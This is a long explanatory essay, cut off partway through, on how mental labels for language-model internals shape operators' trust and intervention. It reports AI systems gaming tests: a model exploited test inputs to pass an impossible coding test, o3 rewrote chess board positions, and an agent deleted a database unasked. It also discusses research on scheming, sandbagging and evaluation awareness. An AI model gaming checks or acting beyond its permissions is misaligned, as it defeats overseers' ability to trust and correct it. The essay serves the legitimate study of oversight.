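# How Human Mental Terms for AI Model Internals Affect Operators' Trust and Oversight

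## What the labels are, and how trust and intervention are measured

Mental labels are words from human psychology, such as "wants", "afraid" or "sees", that researchers and companies apply to states inside an AI model. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from a large body of human writing to predict what text comes next. Operators are the people, including auditors and evaluators, who supervise such systems and can question, override, pause or stop them. Operators rarely examine a model's internal workings directly and instead read descriptions written by other people or programs. The wording of these descriptions might affect how well operators' trust matches the system's reliability and, separately, how readily they intervene.

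In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a coding task with a speed test that no honest solution could pass. They tracked an internal signal they call "desperate" through the transcript. It stayed low during the first attempt, rose as attempts kept failing, and dropped after the model produced code that passed by exploiting a regularity in the test inputs. If an operator's screen showed this signal, the screen's developer could label it "desperate", "active when a task keeps failing", or "Feature 20417" (an invented number).

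The line is the same under all three names, but the operator will interpret it differently under each. A bare number is meaningless to the operator without a manual. "Active when a task keeps failing" gives the operator a reason to look at the task. "Desperate" does too, but it also brings to mind what the operator knows about desperate people, perhaps that they cut corners or deserve sympathy. Some of that may be true of the model and some may not.

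### Where the words come from, and where operators meet them

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each point, which researchers call an activation. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. The strength of the pattern at a given word is a single number, which a screen can plot. A person or a second program chooses the feature's name, often after looking at the passages where the pattern is strongest.

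The researchers chose the word "desperate" before they found the signal it labels. The signal is an emotion vector, an activation pattern they found by having the model process stories about characters who feel a named emotion. The pattern also responds when a user writes about 18 months of unemployment and a fresh eviction notice, and Sofroniew and colleagues report that such vectors do not by themselves track any one party's emotional state, including the assistant's. An operator who reads "desperate: high" could easily think it describes the model when it describes the customer. The plainer label, "active when a task keeps failing", is no safer, because it fits the coding transcript but is wrong for the eviction notice.

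The researchers add that their results do not imply that the model feels anything. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on those of an emotional human. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even that name, arguing that the signals influence the model's output but do not cause the reorganisation of attention, decision speed and motivation that defines emotion in living things.

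Operators meet this vocabulary in product interfaces, interpretability tools and evaluation reports. Chat and coding products often display a reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its final answer, under the heading "thinking". Interpretability tools, which researchers build to examine a model's internals, label features, and one recent kind, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into sentences. Phrases such as "believes it is being tested" tend to appear in evaluation reports, which describe how a model behaved under test. Public summaries use the same words, sometimes slightly less cautiously. The research paper on emotion vectors opens with the observation that language models "sometimes appear to exhibit emotional reactions". Anthropic's plain-language version, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), opens with "All modern language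 models sometimes act like they have emotions."

Where a label appears determines what the reader can do. Someone watching a trace can stop the run within seconds. An auditor reading a long report has time to find out what the writer meant by "believes", and can ask for more tests or advise against a release. An effect found in one setting may be weaker or absent in another.

### What a mental word can change in the reader

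In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) define anthropomorphism as attributing human-like properties to something that is not human. They treat it as an act of interpretation by users, observers, designers and institutions. They distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, in which a maker deliberately gives a system a name, a voice, a face or first-person speech.

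Anthropomorphism by description comes from humanlike language about a system, while anthropomorphism by design comes from humanlike traits of the system itself. The label "desperate" beside a plotted line is purely anthropomorphism by description, because the operator sees no face and hears no voice. The many experiments with talking robots are therefore only indirect evidence about how such labels affect operators.

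Even ordinary verbs may encourage anthropomorphism. Freire and colleagues point out that in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb puts the program in the role of a speaker. They add that the grammar might not cause anthropomorphism by itself but could strengthen it.

Mind perception is the broader process of attributing mental capacities to anything. Psychologists often divide these capacities into two dimensions, agency (planning and acting) and experience (sensing and feeling). Gray and colleagues popularized this division with a survey about 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, in which people's answers varied along those two dimensions. Other researchers have proposed one, three or five dimensions, but the two-dimensional division has held up in work on robots. It is also useful in practice because it predicts different consequences for attributing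 agency and attributing experience.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) measured how much mind people attribute to AI systems before any labels are applied. Its 975 participants, all in the United States, rated 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. They rated agency by how far each entity can plan and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. They rated experience by how far it can feel physical or emotional pain, and how far it can feel pleasure. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, had the highest agency score of the AI systems, about level with a chicken's. ChatGPT's experience score was level with a rock's.

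Members of the public start with some willingness to attribute plans to an AI system and almost none to attribute feelings to it. This baseline can change. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both dimensions after they saw only three short prompts with its replies.

The label "believes it is being tested" leans towards agency and "desperate" towards experience, and there is no good reason to expect them to affect readers in the same way. The theory behind the scales links perceived agency to moral responsibility and perceived experience to a claim to decent treatment. An operator who sees a system as a planner may watch it more closely or overestimate its competence, while one who sees it as suffering may hesitate to stop it. These are predictions rather than findings. Participants in Ladak and colleagues' study judged whole systems from a name,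 a picture and two sentences, and had no opportunity to stop one.

### Trust, reliance and the decision to step in

Trust and reliance are different, and treating them as synonyms causes a good deal of confusion. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect it. For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it.

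People can even rely more on the source they trust less. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human experts above AI systems as sources of knowledge but relied more on the AI systems, because asking a machine was socially easier. With only a trust questionnaire, the researchers would have predicted that students relied more on the human experts.

Calibration is how closely an operator's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches the system's reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do and distrust when trust falls short. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators showed distrust by rejecting automated controllers,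 and they lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely trust follows changes in capability. If a system goes from excellent to poor and the operator's trust hardly changes, resolution is low, even if the average level of trust is about right. This matters for mental labels because a word that makes operators slightly warier in every case might bring their average trust closer to the system's actual capability without helping them recognize when it performs poorly.

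Measurement has lagged behind these definitions. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers test trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, by making a system more or less trustworthy and counting how often people follow it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues for measuring both self-reported trust and trust shown in behaviour over time, because the two can diverge depending on the mode of interaction and how the experimenter frames the risk.

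Counting agreement can also mislead, because someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right nine times in ten will look well calibrated without having judged any of the answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore looked for experiments that objectively measured whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. They kept 22 of 729 search results. Novices took part in 20 of those 22, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about trained auditors.

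*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they judge that a risk calls for it. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, passing a decision upwards or retraining the system. Monitoring breaks down if overseers lack the right information, fail to notice it or misread it. To intervene, they need authority, skill and a feasible action. They must also be willing to intervene, which the paper connects with their tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility.

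A label could act at several of these points. It could make a signal easier to notice or change what the operator takes it to mean. It could also directly affect the operator's willingness to intervene, if stopping something "afraid" feels different from stopping something with a high reading on a numbered feature. But it cannot give an operator the authority to halt the system, and an operator without that authority will not halt it, whatever the label.

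### Three questions that need three comparisons

Studies often run together three questions about labels, and the answers call for different remedies.

A neutral label names a signal without implying a mind, as a feature number or "active when a task keeps failing" does. The number is a poor choice for testing whether a mental word acts differently from a neutral word for the same signal, because it leaves out the mental word's information as well as the implication of a mind. If operators intervene more often after "desperate" than after "feature 20417", the emotional word may have alarmed them, or they may have learned from it that something was going wrong, which they could not have learned from the number. Only a neutral description with roughly the same content can separate these two explanations. Such a description is hard to write because "desperate" also conveys a forecast of what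 comes next. Whether that forecast is a fair part of the information or an unfair addition depends on whether the model actually behaves that way.

A label's accuracy is independent of its vocabulary. The mental term "desperate" may be apt for a given signal, while "active when a task keeps failing" may be false, for instance if the pattern responds to any mention of a deadline. The test of whether false labels mislead operators therefore compares accurate and inaccurate labels in the same vocabulary. If inaccurate labels mislead operators equally in both vocabularies, the checking of labels needs fixing, and a ban on mental words would achieve little.

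Showing any explanation of how a system works may raise or lower reliance on it, regardless of what the explanation says. To test this, an experimenter needs a group that sees the system's output without a label.

A study that compares a false mental label with no label can't show whether its result comes from the presence of a label, the mental vocabulary or the label's inaccuracy. A single experiment could separate these effects with five groups: no label, an accurate mental label, a false mental label, an accurate non-mental label and a false non-mental label.

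### Sensitivity and criterion

Even in a clean comparison, counting how often operators intervene can mislead, because more intervention is not necessarily better oversight. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to this problem, and Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Psychologists first used the theory in studies of perception, to analyse how people decide whether a faint tone was present.

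*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard account, which also applies to oversight. Each case gives the operator a weaker or stronger impression of danger. Harmful cases give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, so a harmless case can look more dangerous than a harmful one. The operator intervenes when the impression passes a threshold. Performance depends on how far apart the two groups lie, which is the operator's sensitivity, and on where the threshold sits, which is the criterion.

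Two observed rates are enough to estimate both. H is the rate at which the operator intervenes in harmful cases, and F is the rate at which the operator intervenes in harmless ones. The function z converts a rate to standard normal units, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

A d' of 0 means the operator cannot tell harmful from harmless, and larger values mean better discrimination. A c of 0 puts the threshold midway between the two groups. The operator needs more evidence before acting when c is positive and less when it is negative.

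An invented example shows what the formulas can detect. An operator reviews 1,000 cases, 50 of them harmful, with a neutral label on the screen, then reviews a comparable set with an alarming label for the same signal. The last column, also invented, adds a soothing label.

| | Neutral label | Alarming label | Soothing label |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
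| Harmful cases stopped, of 50 | 35 | 42 | 26 |
| Needless interventions, of 950 | 95 | about 200 | 38 |
| d' | 1.81 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| c | 0.38 | −0.09 | 0.85 |

The alarming label raised the number of harmful cases stopped from 35 to 42, but it lowered the share of correct decisions from about 89% to 79% because the operator also intervened in more of the harmless cases, which are much more numerous. Sensitivity and the criterion describe the change in the operator, which neither of those figures does. Sensitivity stayed at about 1.8 and the criterion fell from 0.38 to −0.09, so the operator was readier to act but no better at telling cases apart. The soothing label made the operator less ready to act, which avoided most of the needless interventions but let 24 of the 50 harmful cases through, again with no change in sensitivity.

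A lower criterion can be worthwhile. With the alarming label, operators catch seven more cases but intervene needlessly about 105 more times, or 15 times for each extra catch. If a missed case means a leaked database and a needless intervention means a two-minute pause, most organisations should accept that ratio. But they could get the same result by instructing operators to be stricter, without any claim about the model's state of mind. A label is useful as information only if d' goes up.

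Presentation shifts real people's criterion too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 participants to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Compared with participants who had no help, those who got the system's recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence (a shift in c of −0.19), and those who also got an explanation accepted it on even less (−0.34). Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so a study that measured only accuracy would have reported no effect. Participants who knew more about the task beforehand had higher sensitivity but a similar criterion. The experiment tested recommendations on puzzles rather than labels on a model's internals, but its results show the same pattern as the invented example.

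A second demonstration used language models as overseers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations. They varied how thorough an accompanying account of the checking sounded and whether each piece of evidence named the restaurant it described, but kept the evidence itself the same. The overseers caught nearly every planted error in all conditions. In the most susceptible model, however, rejections of correct answers rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one. The effect appeared mainly in three of the models, while the other two, which were stronger, barely changed. How closely people's responses would resemble those of either group is unknown.

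The measure d' is independent of the criterion only if the impressions in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that researchers cannot test this with yes-or-no decisions alone; they need graded confidence ratings. Rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are common in short experiments, have no finite z. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each type, before computing the rates.

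The rarity of harmful cases is a harder problem to solve, because H is calculated from those cases alone. In the invented example, the difference between an H of 0.70 and one of 0.84 is seven cases out of 50, which could well be due to chance. The difference in F is based on 950 cases and is far too large to be due to chance. Researchers studying realistic oversight may therefore establish quickly that a label causes needless interventions, but take much longer to establish that it prevents harm.

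The sign of c also needs care when comparing studies, because it depends on which response counts as "yes". Here "yes" means intervening, so a negative c means readiness to intervene. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting the machine's advice as "yes", so a negative c there means a tendency to accept that advice.

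## Arguments for and against describing model states in mental terms

Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether to describe programs in mental terms, mostly without measuring how those terms affect operators. Both sides still rely on predictions about readers. Critics expect people who read that a system "understands" or is "thinking" to trust it more than it deserves, while defenders expect people who read that it is "desperate" to anticipate problems sooner.

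### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published a humorous paper, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", that criticized programmers for using wishful mnemonics, such as calling a main loop UNDERSTAND or a data structure GOAL. Paine (2009) explains in a blog post that such a name describes what the programmer would like the code to do rather than what it does.

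A programmer who names a loop UNDERSTAND claims that it performs some part of understanding before anyone has shown that it does. The programmer is assuming what the research was meant to establish, and is the first person the name misleads. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, quote McDermott's remedy, which is to call the loop G0034 and then try to convince someone that G0034 implements part of understanding.

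*Danger of suggestive terminology*, by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, reproduces a longer extract with two qualifications that the short quotation leaves out. McDermott approved of naming ordinary code by its purpose, because the programmer already knows how to do the task and is only choosing an implementation. McDermott also suggested replacing the bare number with a name for what the code intrinsically does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. The complaint is about names given before anyone has shown that the code does what they imply, so a mental name could in principle be justified by such evidence.

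The programmer in McDermott's example wrote the loop and could call it anything. Sofroniew and colleagues started with the word "desperate" and looked for a matching emotion vector already in the model. They then checked which texts it responds to and how strengthening it changes the model's behaviour. This is roughly the test McDermott asked for, and a label that passes it is no longer merely wishful. But evidence that a pattern promotes cheating under pressure supports only the part of "desperate" that concerns cheating under pressure.

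If McDermott was right, an unearned name will lead operators to assume an ability that nobody has demonstrated and to check the output less. McDermott also thought such names could backfire later, remarking that "mechanical translation" researchers might still be getting government money if their work had been called "word-by-word text manipulation". Operators who are disappointed by a system with an impressive name may likewise go from trusting it too much to trusting it too little.

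### Replacing the vocabulary

Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and the linguist Emily Bender revived the warning in a February 2026 paper in the journal *First Monday*, subtitled "From wishful mnemonics to accurate nomenclature". They sort humanlike language about AI into eight categories and propose substitutes. Glessmer (2026) summarises these in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing “AI*.

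| Category | Example | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | image recognition | image labelling |
| Products of cognition | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | the model is struggling | none; drop the word |
| Communication | prompt; answer | text input; output |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Human roles | tutor, assistant | describe a tool that people use |
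| Names and pronouns | Who's right? | Is the machine output correct? |
| Biological metaphor | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

In their own article, Bender and Inie argue that describing a system in mental terms attributes to it human abilities it lacks. It also presents the system as the one acting, which hides the people who built it or chose to use it. Because readers form their expectations from such descriptions, Bender and Inie conclude that mental terms produce misplaced trust and blur responsibility. They recommend that writers say what people use a system for. A model may be "good for" drafting letters, but calling it "good at" drafting letters suggests a skill. Even words for failure can imply human abilities, since only something that can pay attention can "ignore" an instruction.

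The point about responsibility applies well to oversight. "The agent deleted the database" omits that someone gave the agent permission to delete databases, and an operator can revoke that permission. But the substitute wordings work better when a person is using a tool than when the tool does something nobody requested. If no one asked for the deletion, "the engineers used the agent to delete the database" is false and hides the fact that the agent acted without being asked, which the operator needs to know.

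The premise about abilities matters for calibration mainly when people infer one ability from another. Bender and Inie hold that even flawless performance of a task would not make a system intelligent. They may be right, but calibration depends only on reliability, so an operator could properly rely on a system that understands nothing. Inie and colleagues give the example of a reader who sees that a system writes well and concludes that it can also give health advice. Readers are more likely to make that inference if told that the system "knows medicine" than if told that it "outputs text about medicine."

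The table has no substitute for emotion labels on internal states, and Glessmer reports only the advice to stop using them. An operator watching a signal rise still needs to call it something, so someone who accepts the whole argument must return to McDermott's second suggestion and describe what triggers it. The prediction is that operators who read the plainer vocabulary will rely less on a system for tasks it hasn't proved good at, and will look sooner for the human decision behind a failure.

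### Calling intermediate text "thinking"

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the word "thinking" and support it with experiments. Language models often do better on hard problems if they first produce a reasoning trace, which Kambhampati and colleagues call "intermediate tokens" (a token is a word or piece of a word). They argue that calling this text "thinking" implies that it records the steps that led to the answer, so that a reader can judge the answer by following them. In their experiments, whether the text made sense was not a reliable guide to whether the answer was correct. Calling it "thinking" therefore encourages more confidence in the answer than the text justifies.

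In ordinary language it is very hard to decide whether a trace is valid, because a model can ramble for pages. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore chose a task in which a program can check every line. They trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, using examples produced by A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each cell n a score,

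f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the steps still to go, here the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. The algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest score next. It prints one line when it adds a cell to its list of candidates and another when it has finished with that cell. A model trained on these printouts writes similar lines before giving a path, and the researchers can check whether the lines form a legitimate run of A*.

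Models trained on correct traces often produced an invalid trace and then a correct path. The researchers then trained other models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze. These models did about as well as the first group, and better on kinds of maze not in their training data. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, which suggests that the traces' consistency mattered more than their meaning.

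Trace length was also an unreliable guide to a problem's difficulty. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote an extremely long trace for a grid with the start and goal in open space, where A* has almost nothing to search. Sometimes it kept writing until it reached its length limit. A reader who took length as a sign of effort would have wrongly concluded that the problem was hard.

These results show that a trace can improve a model's answers without meaning what it appears to mean. They do not show that the traces of large commercial models are equally meaningless, since small models imitating a search algorithm differ from large ones trained on human prose. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that readable meaning in a trace may be accidental, so users cannot depend on it. They exempt tool calls, the commands an AI agent sends to other programs, from this claim because those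 commit the agent to something in the outside world. Tool calls therefore give anyone supervising an agent a more reliable record than its "thinking".

The argument is strongest when someone uses a trace to decide whether an answer is right. Looking for signs of misconduct requires less of the trace. If a trace mentions deleting the failing tests, that is a reason to look at the tests, even if the sentence had no effect on what followed. Kambhampati and colleagues still think it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings, and would have a third party verify the solution or decision.

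Kambhampati and colleagues' position implies that an operator who reads "thinking" will accept plausible wrong answers and mistake a long trace for a careful one, while an operator who reads a neutral name such as "intermediate text" should be more inclined to check the answer by other means. The maze experiments don't test this prediction, because they bear on whether "thinking" is accurate and did not vary the word. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite a user study in which seeing traces made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but it compared traces with no traces. Fluent paragraphs might impress readers just as much under the neutral name.

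### What "deception" requires

Researchers who use the mental term "scheming" accuse an AI system of covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing Nim, and that his 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange.

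Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that a mental term makes a stronger claim than a description of behaviour, and that researchers must rule out simpler explanations before using one. They consider the language in many studies of scheming premature because the researchers had not done this. In one study of "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test), the researchers had trained or instructed the models to give wrong answers, so the results were compatible with the unalarming hypothesis that models tend to follow instructions.

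Another study found that models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use, and concluded that they "often know when they are being evaluated". Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts is a different ability from recognising one's own situation. For example, a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without detecting whether its own computer is indoors.

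They apply the term "deception" only when a system misleads someone with false information while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the truth. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that an item is in stock when it is not. If the chatbot was working from an outdated list, it made an error. To show deception, a researcher would need evidence that the model represented the correct stock level when it gave the false answer. The false answer alone can't supply that evidence, but a well-tested label on the model's internal states might, which is one reason such labels matter to this dispute.

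The standard is demanding, but a study can meet part of it. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim that OpenAI's o3 model used hacking against a chess opponent, because the model tried to rewrite the board positions in 74% of games. They object to counting an unexpected move as a hack, since it may just be a bad move. They also accept that mental terms can be part of a reasonable description of a model's behaviour.

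One objection is that people should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the importance of an outcome must not change anyone's assessment of the evidence. They are right about assessment, but an operator also has to decide how likely scheming must be before acting. An operator who thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent is hiding its actions can report that estimate and still pause the agent. Calling the agent "deceptive" to get it paused would overstate the estimate.

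Their argument suggests that mental terms can mislead operators about when a behaviour will occur. An operator who reads that a model "schemes" will expect the behaviour in other settings, because people treat scheming as a trait, whereas one who reads that the model "gave wrong answers when told to" will look at the instructions. If the second description is accurate, the first operator will intervene in the wrong places and may take later warnings less seriously.

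### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of mental terms, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, people apply the laws of physics. With the design stance, they assume that the thing will work as designed, which is how they predict what an alarm clock will do. With the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People play against chess computers this way because they cannot follow the calculations.

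Dennett argues that a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour reliably and no other practical method would. In his view, there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than this. The second condition rules out absurd cases, such as a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is, because describing the lectern this way predicts nothing that people did not already know.

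An operator can use that condition without accepting Dennett's view of what beliefs are. "Responds to wording typical of evaluations" predicts that the model's behaviour will change when the wording appears. "Believes it is being tested" predicts that it will change whenever anything suggests a test, including an implausibly convenient file or a company that does not exist. The mental description predicts better if the behaviour also changes with cues that nobody had listed, and the neutral one is better if it changes only with the wording.

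Summerfield and colleagues also mention the intentional stance, but as a human tendency that leads people to overestimate animals and machines. The stance can still be a good method of prediction, since a good method can be overused. Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early twentieth century, is an example. Spectators who believed that Hans could add would have predicted his answers correctly as long as he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Those predictions failed only when investigators changed these conditions. Predictive success is therefore weak evidence for a mental description until someone has tested cases where a simpler explanation predicts a different result.

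Dennett's defence also covers fewer labels than it may seem to. In one of his examples, someone remarks that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helps an opponent, although the program's code contains no such rule. The mental term in this example describes what the whole system does. Calling an activation pattern "desperate" also implies that this particular pattern causes the model's behaviour, and successfully predicting that behaviour cannot show that it does.

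An operator who follows Dennett should predict a model's behaviour better in unfamiliar situations. For example, if told that a model believes it is being tested, the operator would discount its good behaviour in the test and watch it more closely after release.

### Anthropic's case for anthropomorphic reasoning

Sofroniew and colleagues argue that avoiding psychological vocabulary has its own dangers. To predict human writing, a model has to learn something about how emotions affect what people do. Developers then train it to play an assistant character. Their instructions cannot cover every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. The resulting internal patterns influence its behaviour. People who refuse to reason about the model in human terms are therefore likely to miss important behaviour or fail to understand it.

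The researchers acknowledge that attributing emotions to a model can lead to misplaced trust or attachment. As an early warning, they propose monitoring for spikes in patterns related to desperation or panic, which could prompt closer scrutiny of what the model does next. Because desperation can arise in many situations, they think this might work better than watching for a list of specific bad behaviours. It might also catch problems that don't show in a transcript, since strengthening the "desperate" pattern sometimes increased cheating while the text remained composed.

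This is a good argument for looking for such patterns. The researchers began with 171 emotion words, and without a human vocabulary they might not have known what to look for. It is a weaker argument for showing the words to operators. Once researchers have found a pattern, an alarm attached to it goes off at the same time whether the pattern is labelled "desperate" or "Feature 20417". The word is useful to operators only if it helps them judge how serious the alarm is and where to look.

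Both sides compare language models to actors. Summerfield and colleagues note that an actor can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to injure anyone after the show. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, whose ideas about the character's feelings shape the performance. They point out that users deal with the character, so the character's psychology is what matters. The analogies conflict only over how consistent the character is across situations, which partly determines how well mental terms predict a model's behavior. Mental terms that describe a model's behavior in a contrived test will help to predict what it does in a customer's codebase if the same assistant appears in both, but not if each scenario calls up a new role.

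Defenders of mental terms predict that operators who see a model's state described as "desperate" will expect shortcuts, inspect the work and intervene before the damage is done. Without such a description, they expect operators to see a calm transcript and let the model continue.

### Words that fit and still suggest too much

Someone can accept most of Anthropic's evidence and still object to the label "desperate." The word implies that something is going wrong and that the model may cut corners, and there is evidence for both. But it also implies a lasting mood, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mainly reflect what is relevant to the text at that moment. Desperation in people also usually shows. An operator who therefore waits for visible panic will miss cheating in calm-sounding output, which the signal was valuable for detecting.

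On this middle view, a mental term is an acceptable description of what a state does, as long as the reader knows which of the term's implications researchers have tested. Writers usually explain this with a definition, such as the one Sofroniew and colleagues give for "functional emotions".

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, doubt that giving mental terms technical definitions is enough to stop them from misleading readers. Polysemy means that a word has several related meanings, and they call it strategic when speakers gain from using two of those meanings at once. They coin "glosslighting" for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar sense while keeping the option of retreating to the technical one. Their examples include a well-known 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, a technique that gets a model to write out intermediate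 steps. The paper's title states that the technique "elicits reasoning", although its text leaves open whether the model is "actually" reasoning.

They argue that speakers gain funding, attention and trust from the familiar meaning and can use the technical meaning to defend themselves against criticism. They conclude that speakers who choose such words are morally responsible for the misunderstanding, even if they did not intend it, because anyone can foresee that readers outside the field will take the familiar meaning. In their view, speakers are still responsible if they add scare quotes or a footnote.

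A mental term can be accurate even if the researchers who use it benefit from it. A company may profit from the attention that the word "desperate" attracts and still have found a pattern that predicts cheating. A company could also profit from bland language, such as calling it an "output error" when its model worked around a security control. Possible self-interest gives readers a reason to ask for the evidence behind a term, but only that evidence can show whether the term is accurate.

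It is also hard to decide where objections to such terms should stop. LaCroix and colleagues list "language model" and "alignment" as examples, and Turner's list of suspect terms includes "training" and "learning". A rule against every technical word with a suggestive everyday meaning would leave researchers with very few words to use. LaCroix and colleagues accept metaphors that are provisional, limited and confined to a field. They cite "reward", which passed from the psychology of learning into computer science and then helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do. They worry about such words reaching people who do not share the specialists' assumptions.

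Operators often see mental terms without their definitions. For example, an evaluator may define "believes" as a measurable difference in behaviour and then write that a model "believes it is being tested", but the operator may receive only that sentence. LaCroix and colleagues would expect the operator to take the everyday meaning and act on it. They also claim that disclaimers do not help, which an experimenter could test by giving some operators the label with its definition and others the label alone.

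### Where the two sides disagree about operators

Critics and defenders of mental terms often have different words in mind. Critics worry most about terms that make a system sound capable, such as "understands" and "thinking", and expect operators to accept output they should have checked. Defenders focus on terms that indicate a problem, such as "desperate", and expect operators to intervene earlier and in the right cases. Both could be correct, so a company might reasonably remove "thinking" from its chat window but still show "desperate" to its safety team.

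Defenders and critics of mental terms disagree about warning words such as "desperate". The defenders' case depends on these words improving operators' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell real problems from false alarms. If the critics are right, operators will apply their associations with desperate people to the model, and the words will mainly lower their criterion, so that they intervene more readily whether or not there is a problem. The word might instead make some operators pity the system and hesitate to stop it.

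Two cases would help to separate these predictions. In one, the signal is high and the model is about to cheat, but its text is calm. In the other, the signal is high because a customer has written about an eviction, and the model is doing nothing wrong. If the mental word improves operators' forecasts, those who see "desperate" should do better than those who see "active in text about desperate situations." If the word only alarms them, they will stop more runs in both cases. Sofroniew and colleagues tested models rather than operators, and the user study that Kambhampati and colleagues cite compared having a trace with not having one, so neither has made this comparison.

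## Laboratory tests of labels on features and emotion vectors

Operators can't know how much to trust a label unless someone has measured how often it is right. For a reading such as "desperate: high", this means measuring how often the signal rises when nothing is wrong and how often it stays low when something is wrong. Researchers have begun to measure these errors, but more often for labels such as "coffee" than for mental terms.

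Some researchers find signals in a model, usually with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, and then name them, though the names can be wrong guesses. For emotion vectors, researchers start with a chosen word and look for a matching pattern, but that pattern can also reflect whatever else tends to accompany the word.

### From activations to features

Models seem to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each concept is spread over many numbers, and a single number rarely has one meaning. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to undo this mixing.

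Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used a ready-made set of these autoencoders for a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The model processes text in 32 stages, called layers, and there is one autoencoder for each. It takes an activation x, which here has 4,096 numbers, and computes a list of 32,768 feature strengths:

f = φ(Wx + b)

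W and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns in training, and φ sets most of the results to zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up a fixed direction d for each feature, multiplied by that feature's strength:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

In the standard design, training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

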